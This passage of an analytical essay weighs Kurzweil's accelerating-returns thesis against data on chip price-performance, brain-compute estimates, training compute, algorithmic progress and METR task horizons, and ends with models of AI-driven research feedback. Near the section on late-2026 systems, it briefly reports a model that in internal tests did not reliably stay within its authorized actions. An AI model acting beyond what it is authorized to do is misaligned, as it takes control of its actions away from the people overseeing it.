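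The 2024 book's doubling time of 16 months is a little shorter, probably because it compares computers of 2005, which mostly handled 32-bit numbers, with a chip that does 8-bit operations. If an 8-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 32-bit one, Kurzweil's 11,200-fold gain becomes 2,800-fold, and the doubling time becomes 19 months. Precision also affects the comparison with the P100, whose best format was 16-bit. Counting every operation equally would give the GB300 another factor of four for its 4-bit arithmetic and reduce the doubling time to about 15 months. Kurzweil has since cited an Nvidia chip that does half a trillion calculations per second for a dollar. Even without an adjustment for precision, that is about a fiftieth of what the formula gives for 2024.

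Defenders of the double exponential answer that short periods are misleading. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023) argues that recent studies find doubling times of two years or more because they cover only graphics chips, which follow their own S-curve. It argues that another technology will bring computing back to the long-run trend. The essay gives a doubling time of 0.93 years for that trend and predicts a gain of about 1,000 times by 2030, compared with about 10 times on a plain exponential. At the present growth rate of 49 percent a year, the gain would be about 16 times.

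The essay adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and finds it on trend, although the card delivers less than a hundredth of what the 2001 formula predicts. A gap of that size is easy to miss on a logarithmic chart. Jurvetson's updated version of the chart, in *The Moore's Law update for 128 years* (2024), covers 21 powers of ten, so a hundredfold shortfall takes up less than a tenth of its height.

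The evidence therefore counts against the double exponential and the hyperbola that fitted the data in 2011. Computing is still improving exponentially, but the doubling time has lengthened. Growth of 49 percent a year is a logarithmic rate of about 40 percent, close to the 37 percent that Nordhaus found for 1945–1980 and well below his 64 percent for the years after 1980. His measure differs from Epoch AI's, so the similarity to his earlier figure may be partly coincidence, but the slowdown since 2006 is too large to attribute to the difference in method.

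### What slowed down

For decades, as transistors shrank, more of them fitted on a chip and each could switch faster. They also needed a lower voltage, so a chip with more transistors didn't have to run hotter. Kurzweil's yearly doubling depended on both the growing number of transistors and their rising speed.

Clock speed was the first to level off. By the mid-2000s, engineers could not lower the voltage much further, because a transistor at very low voltage never switches off completely and leaks current. Raising the speed at a fixed voltage produces more heat than a fan can remove. Intel's processors went from 16 megahertz in 1985 to 3,800 megahertz in 2004, an almost 240-fold increase. Over the next twenty years, its fastest desktop chips reached about 6,200 megahertz, only a 1.6-fold increase. With speed nearly constant, doubling the transistors every two years doubles performance only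 every two years, half the rate Kurzweil had projected.

The cost of transistors also began to fall more slowly. Each new generation of chips needs more manufacturing steps and more expensive machines. In 2023 Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, presented an estimate that the cost per transistor had barely fallen since the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s. Chip makers dispute how widely this applies. If the estimate is right, a chip with twice as many transistors now costs nearly twice as much, and Moore's law can continue without making computing much cheaper.

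Some parts of a chip have almost stopped shrinking. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, uses the same size of memory cell in the main version of its 3-nanometre process as in its 5-nanometre process. Processors keep the data they are using in these cells, so designers can't shrink the whole chip as much as its logic.

### What took over

Engineers kept performance growing by using transistors differently. An ordinary processor uses much of its area to work out what to do next, so that it can finish one stream of instructions as fast as possible. A graphics chip has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work at the same time. It is less flexible, but it suits drawing pictures, which involves millions of similar calculations that don't depend on one another. Neural networks also consist mostly of such calculations, so researchers began training them on graphics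 chips.

Specialized AI chips take this further. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers, so Google's TPUs and the "tensor cores" in Nvidia's chips have circuits that do little else. One instruction starts hundreds or thousands of multiplications, and the chip spends less energy on fetching instructions and moving data. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman finds that AI chips' speed with 16-bit numbers rose by 36 percent a year. He attributes this to more transistors, better manufacturing and specialized design, and says tensor cores and new number formats added further gains.

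Lower precision saves circuits because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. As in long multiplication by hand, every digit of one number must be multiplied by every digit of the other, so an 8-bit multiplier needs roughly a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 32-bit one. According to Epoch AI, the number of bits determines how many operations a given area of chip can do each second. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors fairly well because they add up many small contributions, and no single one matters much. But this source of growth is limited, because chip makers have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and only two more halvings are possible before they reach a single bit.

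Faster arithmetic is of little use if the data arrive too slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the speed of AI chips was doubling every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and the rate at which they could read it were doubling about every four years. To narrow this gap, manufacturers use high-bandwidth memory, a stack of about a dozen memory chips connected by vertical wires and mounted beside the processor. Advanced packaging, the process that joins the parts, also lets several processor chips work as if they were one.

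A count of operations doesn't properly measure these improvements. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw 8-bit computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for this purpose. If price-performance had also risen by 49 percent that year, a dollar would have bought about 2.6 times as much of this capacity, which is faster growth than Kurzweil's formula requires. This is the best recent evidence for his side, but it covers only one year and one kind of work, and part of the gain came from memory catching up after a long lag.

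### A sixth paradigm or more of the fifth?

If graphics and AI chips are a new paradigm, they support Kurzweil's claim that a new method takes over when progress in the old one levels off. If they belong to the fifth paradigm, the integrated circuit, then the next shift, which he predicted would come by 2019, is overdue.

Supporters of Kurzweil's curve disagree about whether graphics chips began a new paradigm. Jurvetson treats the moves from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to AI chips as transitions within the integrated-circuit era. The 2023 essay on exponential growth treats graphics chips as a separate paradigm. Kurzweil defines a paradigm as a method, which allows both readings. His own example of a method is shrinking transistors, and by that standard AI chips still belong to the fifth paradigm, integrated circuits. But parallel arithmetic with low-precision numbers is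 also a method, and it has produced much of the recent gain, so it could count as a new paradigm.

Kurzweil's list of past paradigms doesn't provide a consistent rule for what counts as a new one either. The changes from relays to vacuum tubes and from tubes to transistors replaced the switch, the part that turns a current on and off. The change from separate transistors to integrated circuits kept the same switch but changed how it was manufactured. Integrated circuits wouldn't count as a separate paradigm if a new switch were required. But if a new way of arranging transistors is enough, graphics chips and advanced packaging might also qualify, as might several changes between 1960 and 2000 that Kurzweil left out.

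Kurzweil predicted that engineers would build upwards, and in memory they have. The flash memory in phones now has more than 300 layers, and high-bandwidth memory is a stack of separate chips. Processors are still nearly flat, mainly because of heat. A block of circuits produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface, so adding layers makes cooling harder. One commenter on the 2023 essay argues that, for this reason, most transistors in a deep stack would have to stay switched off. The brain avoids the problem by running its connections very slowly on about 20 watts. Carbon nanotubes, Kurzweil's favourite candidate, have been used in laboratory processors but have not reached the market.

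The claim about paradigms is hard to refute without a rule set beforehand. If growth continues, a supporter can always find a new method to credit, and if it slows, the supporter can say that the next method is still coming. A specific growth rate would have made a better rule. Kurzweil's formula implied that the successor would double price-performance in less than a year, and no technology has done that over any long stretch since 2005. Someone who only required exponential growth to continue at some rate would say that the new technology had successfully replaced the old one.

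### Electricity and heat

Energy efficiency is improving a little more slowly than price-performance. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) implies a doubling about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, with figures from 2026, still gives roughly 40 percent a year. For complete AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds an improvement of 34 percent a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

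Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so running one constantly for four years at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour costs about $2,500 before cooling, less than a tenth of the chip's price. The harder problem is getting enough power to one place. The power needs of the leading AI supercomputer doubled every year, reaching about 300 megawatts in March 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculates that the leading machine of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if the trend continued. The difficulty of supplying that much power could slow the growth of the largest machines, even while individual chips kept getting cheaper.

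Physics also sets a minimum for the energy of a calculation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times as much. An operation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than that. If each operation erased a thousand bits, efficiency could double about 18 more times, which would take 36 years at the current rate. Present transistors will probably reach practical limits much earlier, because of the same leakage that ended the rise in clock speeds.

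Kurzweil's curve would reach the physical limit sooner. It gives 2 × 10²⁶ cps for $1,000 in 2049. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, such a machine would produce at least 570 kilowatts of heat, and at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its owner would within a day spend more on electricity than on the machine. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil discussed reversible computing, in which a computer avoids erasing information and so escapes Landauer's limit. This works in principle, but the computer has to do extra steps and keep its intermediate results, and nobody has built a competitive reversible computer.

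### Supply and prices

At present, shortages limit computing more than physics does. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that one company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips and that demand exceeds supply. In 2025, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production more than the processors did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. AI chips used over 90 percent of that year's output of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI reports that the price of this memory jumped in early 2026. Such a shortage can raise the price of computing even as the technology improves.

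Price-performance also depends on the seller's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that the components of AI chips from four designers cost about $53 billion in 2025, while its sales data indicate that spending on AI chips that year was nearly $200 billion. The two figures don't cover exactly the same companies, but buyers evidently paid several times the cost of the parts. The TPU v6e looks 2.5 times as cost-effective as the GB300 partly because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. If competition brought prices down towards costs, price-performance could rise two- or threefold within a few years without any technical progress. On the chart, this one-time gain would look like a resumption of Kurzweil's curve.

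Chip prices also leave out servers, networks and buildings, which add substantially to the cost of AI hardware, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. Concrete, transformers and cooling equipment don't improve by 49 percent a year, so if chips keep getting cheaper, these other costs will make up a growing share of the cost of a calculation.

Large orders could speed up progress if Wright's law holds for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the total ever sold grows at about the same rate, and price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, then w is about 0.44 (the logarithm of 1.49 divided by that of 2.5), and cost falls 26 percent with each doubling of the total. If sales growth slowed to 50 percent a year, the computing a dollar buys would grow by only about 19 percent a year, doubling every four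 years.

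## Has cheaper computing led to machine intelligence?

Cheaper chips lead to machine intelligence only if someone has the right software to run on them. In 2011, two critics made this argument against Kurzweil's predicted date of 2045. Both their argument and his can now be checked against what has happened in the fifteen years since.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

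Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step takes more work. In the extracts reprinted by *Existential risk from AI*, they add that neuroscience advances irregularly, with unpredictable breakthroughs and new theories that sometimes make researchers reconsider questions they thought were settled. Scanning a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because a map of its wiring is no use without a model of how each part behaves.

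Walsh applies the same idea to AI research. If each generation of a system improves by only half as much as the one before, the system can improve forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent. Or systems might improve at a steady rate while the problems they have to solve get harder at a faster rate.

Kurzweil answered in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long extracts from his reply. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and could eventually stop holding. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict the path of a single molecule but the gas as a whole behaves very regularly. He also thought they had confused one paradigm, which does end, with the longer trend. On the brain's complexity, he repeated his argument that the genome is too small to specify every connection separately.

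The comparison with a gas works better for chip prices than for brain science. Thousands of engineering projects contribute to the price of computing, so a failure in one hardly affects the total. Understanding cognition could depend on a handful of ideas, too few for their effects to average out.

Kurzweil and Allen disagreed less than they seemed to. Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a brain without understanding it, and Hanson's *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* points out that he and Allen therefore both rejected that shortcut. They disagreed about how fast the understanding would come, and neither had good data. AI Impacts objects that Allen's claims are too qualitative to show that progress will be too slow to meet a particular date. Kurzweil did estimate the rate of software progress. In *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he wrote that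 software productivity doubles about every six years. That is only 12 percent a year, so most of the progress he expected had to come from hardware and from studying the brain.

### Why the brain's computing rate does not give a date

Even a perfect forecast of computing power would leave out most of what determines when AI arrives, according to Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the date depends on three things. One is the computing power available at time t, which can be written C(t). Another is how much people know about building intelligent systems, K(t). The last is how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge, R(K). Human-level AI becomes possible when

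C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Moravec and Kurzweil had a good graph of C, but nobody had a graph of K or knew the function R. The brain provides only one data point, the amount of computing evolution needed using methods quite unlike an engineer's. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with energy use, since the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

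He does think the direction is predictable. Knowledge accumulates, so R falls while C rises, and at some point C exceeds R. He also expects that a machine could match a human mind with less computing than the brain uses. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a great deal in parallel that a chip could do sequentially in fewer steps.

His essay is a dialogue in which an imaginary Moravec makes a reasonable reply. Evolution has no foresight, so once engineers have as much computing power as evolution needed, arranging it properly shouldn't be very hard. Yudkowsky answers that by the same reasoning, existing supercomputers should be better at matching the vision and agility of a spider. The history of supercomputers also counts against the reply. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected them to reach 10 trillion operations per second, which was then his estimate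 for the brain, by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator was already well past that speed in 2002, but it was used to model the climate.

The most careful estimate of the brain's computing makes the same gap visible. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts on how much computing would be enough to do everything a human brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, relies most on a count of signals between neurons:

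- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections.
- An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross those connections every second.
- Modelling the effect of each signal takes between 1 and 100 operations.

Carlsmith's method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, a range he thinks also covers learning and the decisions of individual neurons. Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ are both within it. Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

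Carlsmith also repeated Moravec's calculation from the retina, with much less precise results. Moravec put the retina at 10⁹ calculations per second, but recent neural networks that predict its output use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. The whole brain is equivalent to between a thousand and a million retinas, depending on whether the comparison uses volume, neurons, connections or energy. The resulting estimates for the brain range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ calculations per second.

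All these figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith compares them to a count of the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough, but a better builder might need far fewer. In 2020 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's Fugaku, performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, more than the top of his main range. On his best guess, people already had the hardware for a human-level mind but lacked the software, as Allen and Greaves had said.

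### Training turned computing into software

The software came mostly from training neural networks. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. To train a language model, engineers give it a piece of text and have it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program measures the error, works out how a small change to each weight would have reduced it, makes those changes, and moves on to more text. After hundreds of billions of repetitions, the weights hold a program that nobody wrote and that researchers still only partly understand.

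Training a model takes far more computing than running it. For a typical language model with N weights, producing one token takes about 2N operations, and training on D tokens takes about 6ND. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Running it at ten tokens a second takes about 3.5 × 10¹² operations per second, less than the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. At that rate, it would have to run for more than 2,800 years to use as much computing as its training did. Moravec and Kurzweil had compared the brain with the computing needed to run a machine, but the computing needed to train one turned out to be the harder limit.

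Both sides of the 2011 debate were therefore partly wrong. Kurzweil expected the methods to come from detailed brain scans, but the designers of neural networks did not use such scans, though they did borrow the idea of simple units with adjustable connections from the brain. Allen and Greaves were right that brain science would not advance fast enough to provide the software. But they also wrote that nobody could create it without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and engineers have since produced much capable software without one.

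Kurzweil's argument from the genome, that a compact design plus learning could produce a very complicated mind, has held up better than his plan to scan brains. A basic program that defines and trains a model like GPT-3 fits in a few hundred lines of code, while the model's learned weights take up about 350 billion bytes.

Training also offers a partial answer to Yudkowsky. If computing can produce software, an estimate of the computing needed for training includes some of the difficulty of finding the software. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used such estimates in a 2020 forecast. She estimated the growth of "effective" training computation, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them, and compared it with several guesses about how much would be enough for transformative AI. One guess was the computing a human brain does as a person grows up, and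 another was all the computing done by animal brains during evolution. Most of the others were estimates of the computing needed to train a neural network about as powerful as the brain. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Yudkowsky thought this repeated Moravec's mistake, because evolution and engineers use computing so differently that we can infer little about one from the other. A defender could treat the forecast as a rough upper limit. If even a wasteful method becomes affordable by the 2050s, researchers will probably have found a more efficient one before then.

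Six years later, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened. Her assumptions about spending and the price of computing were close, but she had expected algorithms to become only about 30 percent more efficient each year, far below the 200 percent estimate Alexander uses. Effective computation had therefore grown about 10.7-fold a year, while her forecast and a later version by Tom Davidson implied about 3.6-fold. Closing a trillion-fold gap takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

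Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image recognition, then lowered it. She wrote that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. That rate corresponds roughly to Yudkowsky's K, which he said nobody could graph. People can now graph part of it, at least after the fact, which counts in Cotra's favour. But the 2030 date still depends on her guesses about how much training is enough, and nobody can check those until such a system exists.

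### Chips, money and algorithms

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much of the recent progress came from cheaper chips. The table uses the growth rates that Alexander takes from Epoch AI, 3.6-fold a year for actual training computation and 3-fold for algorithms. It also uses Epoch AI's estimate that price-performance has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. Dividing 3.6 by 1.49 gives the growth due to larger budgets and longer training runs. The sources of progress multiply one another, so the last column compares their logarithms.

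| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.5 | 17% |
| More spending and longer training runs | 2.4 | 37% |
| Better algorithms | 3.0 | 46% |

The figure for algorithms is the least certain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over that interval, the yearly improvement ranges from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and the share due to cheaper chips ranges from 14 to 21 percent.

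Algorithms may also not be a separate source at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) looked for the individual inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Its small experiments and results from other studies explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of that came from the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the amount of computing, so a company with 2012 budgets would have gained much less from it. Part of the gain attributed to algorithms in the table therefore also required money and cheap chips.

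Over a longer period, spending looks even more important. In 2012 AlexNet, which made deep learning famous, trained for about a week on two gaming graphics cards, using about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, a billion times as many. Even if computing per dollar had grown 49 percent a year for all thirteen years, cheaper chips would account for a factor of only about 180. The remaining factor of more than 5 million came from buying far more chips and running them for longer.

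Yet the companies might never have spent so much if chips hadn't improved. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 cost roughly $490 million. At 2012 computing prices, it would have cost nearly $90 billion, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying that. Cheaper chips therefore also encouraged the spending, as Kurzweil expected. But spending can't keep rising this fast for long. If it grows 2.4-fold a year, the cost of a training run will rise from half a billion dollars to $50 billion in a little over five years.

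Kurzweil's price trend is more useful for explaining why neural networks began to work when they did. Researchers had popularized the basic training method by 1986 but could afford only small networks. On Nordhaus's figures, computing became roughly 360,000 times as cost-effective over the next twenty years. That improvement, together with the large collections of labelled pictures that the internet made possible, best explains why the breakthrough came around 2012 and not in 1990. Since then, cheaper chips have been necessary, but most of the extra speed has come from higher spending and better methods.

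### Have AI methods replaced one another?

Kurzweil's idea of paradigms was about hardware, but it can also apply to methods of building AI. It fits if a new method spreads beyond its niche and replaces the old one as the old one's progress levels off.

In the 1990s, neural networks were confined to niches such as reading handwritten cheques for American banks, while most researchers preferred other methods. In computer vision, programmers usually decided which features of a picture a program should look for, but progress with this approach had slowed by 2012. In that year's ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories, a deep neural network called AlexNet got 15 percent wrong and the next best team 26 percent. Within a few years nearly every serious entrant used neural networks.

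Until a second change began in 2024, companies had improved language models mainly by enlarging pretraining, in which they train bigger networks to predict more text. Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that ten times as much computing reduced their measure of prediction error by only about 11 percent. By late 2024 companies had also used much of the good text on the internet.

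OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, added reinforcement learning for reasoning. During training, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and the reasoning that led to correct answers becomes more likely. At run time, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it usually does better with more time.

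There are good reasons to see this as one S-curve taking over from another. The new method arrived just as people began to worry about the old one, and it had already worked in a niche, where programs such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned board games by reinforcement. Progress also sped up. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, finds that the best score on its index of AI ability rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

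But reinforcement learning builds on pretraining, whereas transistors replaced vacuum tubes. A reasoning model starts as a pretrained one, and a better starting point makes the later training more productive. It is also unclear whether pretraining had reached a limit. The 2020 scaling law showed diminishing returns from the start, so it predicted small gains from a larger model in 2024. And the speed-up that Epoch AI finds starts five months before o1 appeared. The estimated start date could easily be off by that much, but the timing is not strong evidence that reasoning caused the speed-up.

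Alexander also sees a bend in the data around 2024, but he doesn't think it was big enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had expected. He thinks the scaling laws have mostly held and that companies have improved AI by using more effective computation in much the same kind of system.

If reasoning models follow their own S-curve, it should have started to flatten by now. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out that companies had begun with little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it tenfold every few months. He thought it might take only a year or so for reinforcement learning to use about as much computing as the rest of training. After that, it could grow no faster than the total computing used for training, and progress might slow. Epoch AI's index shows no such slowdown up to September 2026. Companies may have found other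 improvements, or the index may not be sensitive enough to show a slowdown.

So far, the change in 2024 looks more like the addition of a second method to a first that was still improving. Kurzweil would be right that progress continued, but the mechanism he described fits 2012 much better. A clearer test would be to train models with only the older method, year after year, and see whether their scores level off while scores from the combined method keep rising. Nobody has published a long series of such results for the largest models, partly because of the cost.

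### What the systems of late 2026 can do

Two measures give the longest record of recent progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single scale, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives models software tasks that skilled people have also done. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

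| Model | Date | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The index rose by 9.4 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and by 14.1 a year from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, whose score Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. For example, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimates 4.2 months for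 the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time.

Epoch AI's index and METR's scale describe much the same progress, but since 2024 the first has risen roughly in a straight line and the second exponentially. This illustrates Walsh's objection that the shape of the curve depends on the scale. It also makes it hard to judge Vinge's half-joking law that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware. He seems to be right on Epoch AI's index, where exponentially growing computation has produced steady gains, but wrong on METR's scale. Choosing the better scale would require deciding whether going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is as big a step as going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

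METR's results have also become less precise. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls any value above 16 hours unreliable, because METR has too few long tasks. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. In March 2026, a correction to the statistical method lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. The tasks are mostly programming problems that a computer can grade, so the results may not apply to work that has unclear goals or involves other people.

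A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most jobs. METR's original estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent reliability but only about 25 minutes at 80 percent. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggests a simple model in which an AI system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. On that model, a system with a 16-hour horizon would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. The real results don't follow the model exactly, but they show that systems are highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than their 50 percent horizon.

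Performance can also depend heavily on the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with other software that used OpenAI's tools for managing what the model keeps in view. A capable system may still do things its users did not ask for. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do.

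### Can the data show a ceiling?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fit an S-curve to the same METR time horizons and find that the point of fastest growth had already passed. They also propose a model in which basic ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve, so that adding reasoning produces a temporary burst of growth. They present this work as a warning that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they do not claim to have a reliable forecast of their own.

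Newer results count against the first of these fits, at least if it describes the time horizon itself rather than its logarithm. A logistic curve grows fastest halfway to its ceiling, and after that point it can't double again. The highest value in METR's January 2026 table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, so a curve already past its halfway point would have a ceiling below 11 hours. METR has since reported about 12 hours for one model and at least 16 for another. But the wide margin of error for Opus 4.6, one of these models, includes values below 11 hours, so the results don't rule out a ceiling that low.

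The model with two S-curves is harder to test because it allows for another burst of growth if researchers find a third source of ability. That would be Kurzweil's cascade, and the existing data can't show whether it will happen.

Scores on a single test follow an S-curve because no model can score more than 100 percent. They flatten as models approach that limit, even if the models' abilities keep growing, so a logistic curve fitted to them may only reflect the test's limit. METR's set of tasks has a similar limit at around 16 hours, so an apparent slowdown there would be hard to interpret until METR adds longer tasks.

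A real ceiling would be difficult to see in advance. When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 10 percent, and estimates of the doubling time already differ by more than that. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows tenfold in about 13 months. Current data can therefore count against a ceiling that models should already have reached, but they can't rule out one a year away.

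## Does technology speed up its own progress enough?

Past trends can't show what will happen once AI systems do much of the research behind their successors. Kurzweil's argument starts from this kind of feedback, in which each round of technology helps people make the next. Feedback clearly exists in computing and AI, but it doesn't guarantee acceleration. A microphone near a loudspeaker always picks up some of the speaker's sound, but the sound builds to a howl only if it comes back louder on each pass. Whether technological progress accelerates depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder it makes the next improvement to find.

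### What is one more idea worth?

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen if machines as capable as human computer scientists were put to work improving computers. Ord reduces the idea to a simple series. If computing speed takes two years to double, the machines then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite.

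Solomonoff's own model also includes money. He calls the size of the research community c, counting both people and machines, and the computing power that a dollar buys x. Both start at 1, and R is the rate of spending on machines:

- dc/dt = Rx, so the community grows faster as machines get cheaper.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac, so the growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community. The constant A makes x double every four years if people do all the work.

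If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculates that c then becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting the budget by 99 percent makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices soon make up for a small budget. Solomonoff did not expect an actual infinity, but he thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

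His result depends on A staying constant. A given amount of research must always raise x by the same percentage, however advanced computers already are. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, made the same assumption when he set computing speed V equal to e^W, where W is knowledge. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at the rate dW/dt = V, and

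dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V²

Starting from V = 1, the solution is V = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. One unit of time is about 1.4 times the starting doubling time. If that doubling time is two years, V becomes infinite after 2.9 years, compared with four in Ord's series, because in Moravec's model each small gain speeds up progress immediately instead of only after a full doubling.

Kurzweil's basic model makes computing power proportional to knowledge, so each new unit of knowledge adds a fixed amount of computing power, rather than a fixed percentage as in Moravec's model. Suppose ten units of knowledge raise computing power from 1 to 2. Ten more raise it to 4 in Moravec's model but only to 3 in Kurzweil's. After a hundred units, it reaches 1,024 in Moravec's model and 11 in Kurzweil's.

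| Model | Effect of one more unit of knowledge on computing power | Growth when computers do the research |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's basic model | Adds a fixed amount | Exponential |
| Kurzweil's W log W | Adds an amount that slowly increases | Double exponential |
| Solomonoff and Moravec | Multiplies it by a fixed factor | Infinite at a finite date |

Kurzweil borrowed the idea of a network effect from the internet and used W log W to represent it, so that each piece of knowledge becomes slightly more useful as others accumulate.

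Moravec gave good examples of inventions whose benefits multiply. If one invention halves the number of steps in a calculation, another doubles the computing that a given number of circuits can do, and a third doubles the circuits that fit in a given space, together they make a computer eight times as powerful. But he called his assumption that knowledge multiplies in this way "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. For example, a better sorting method replaces the previous one, so their benefits don't multiply.

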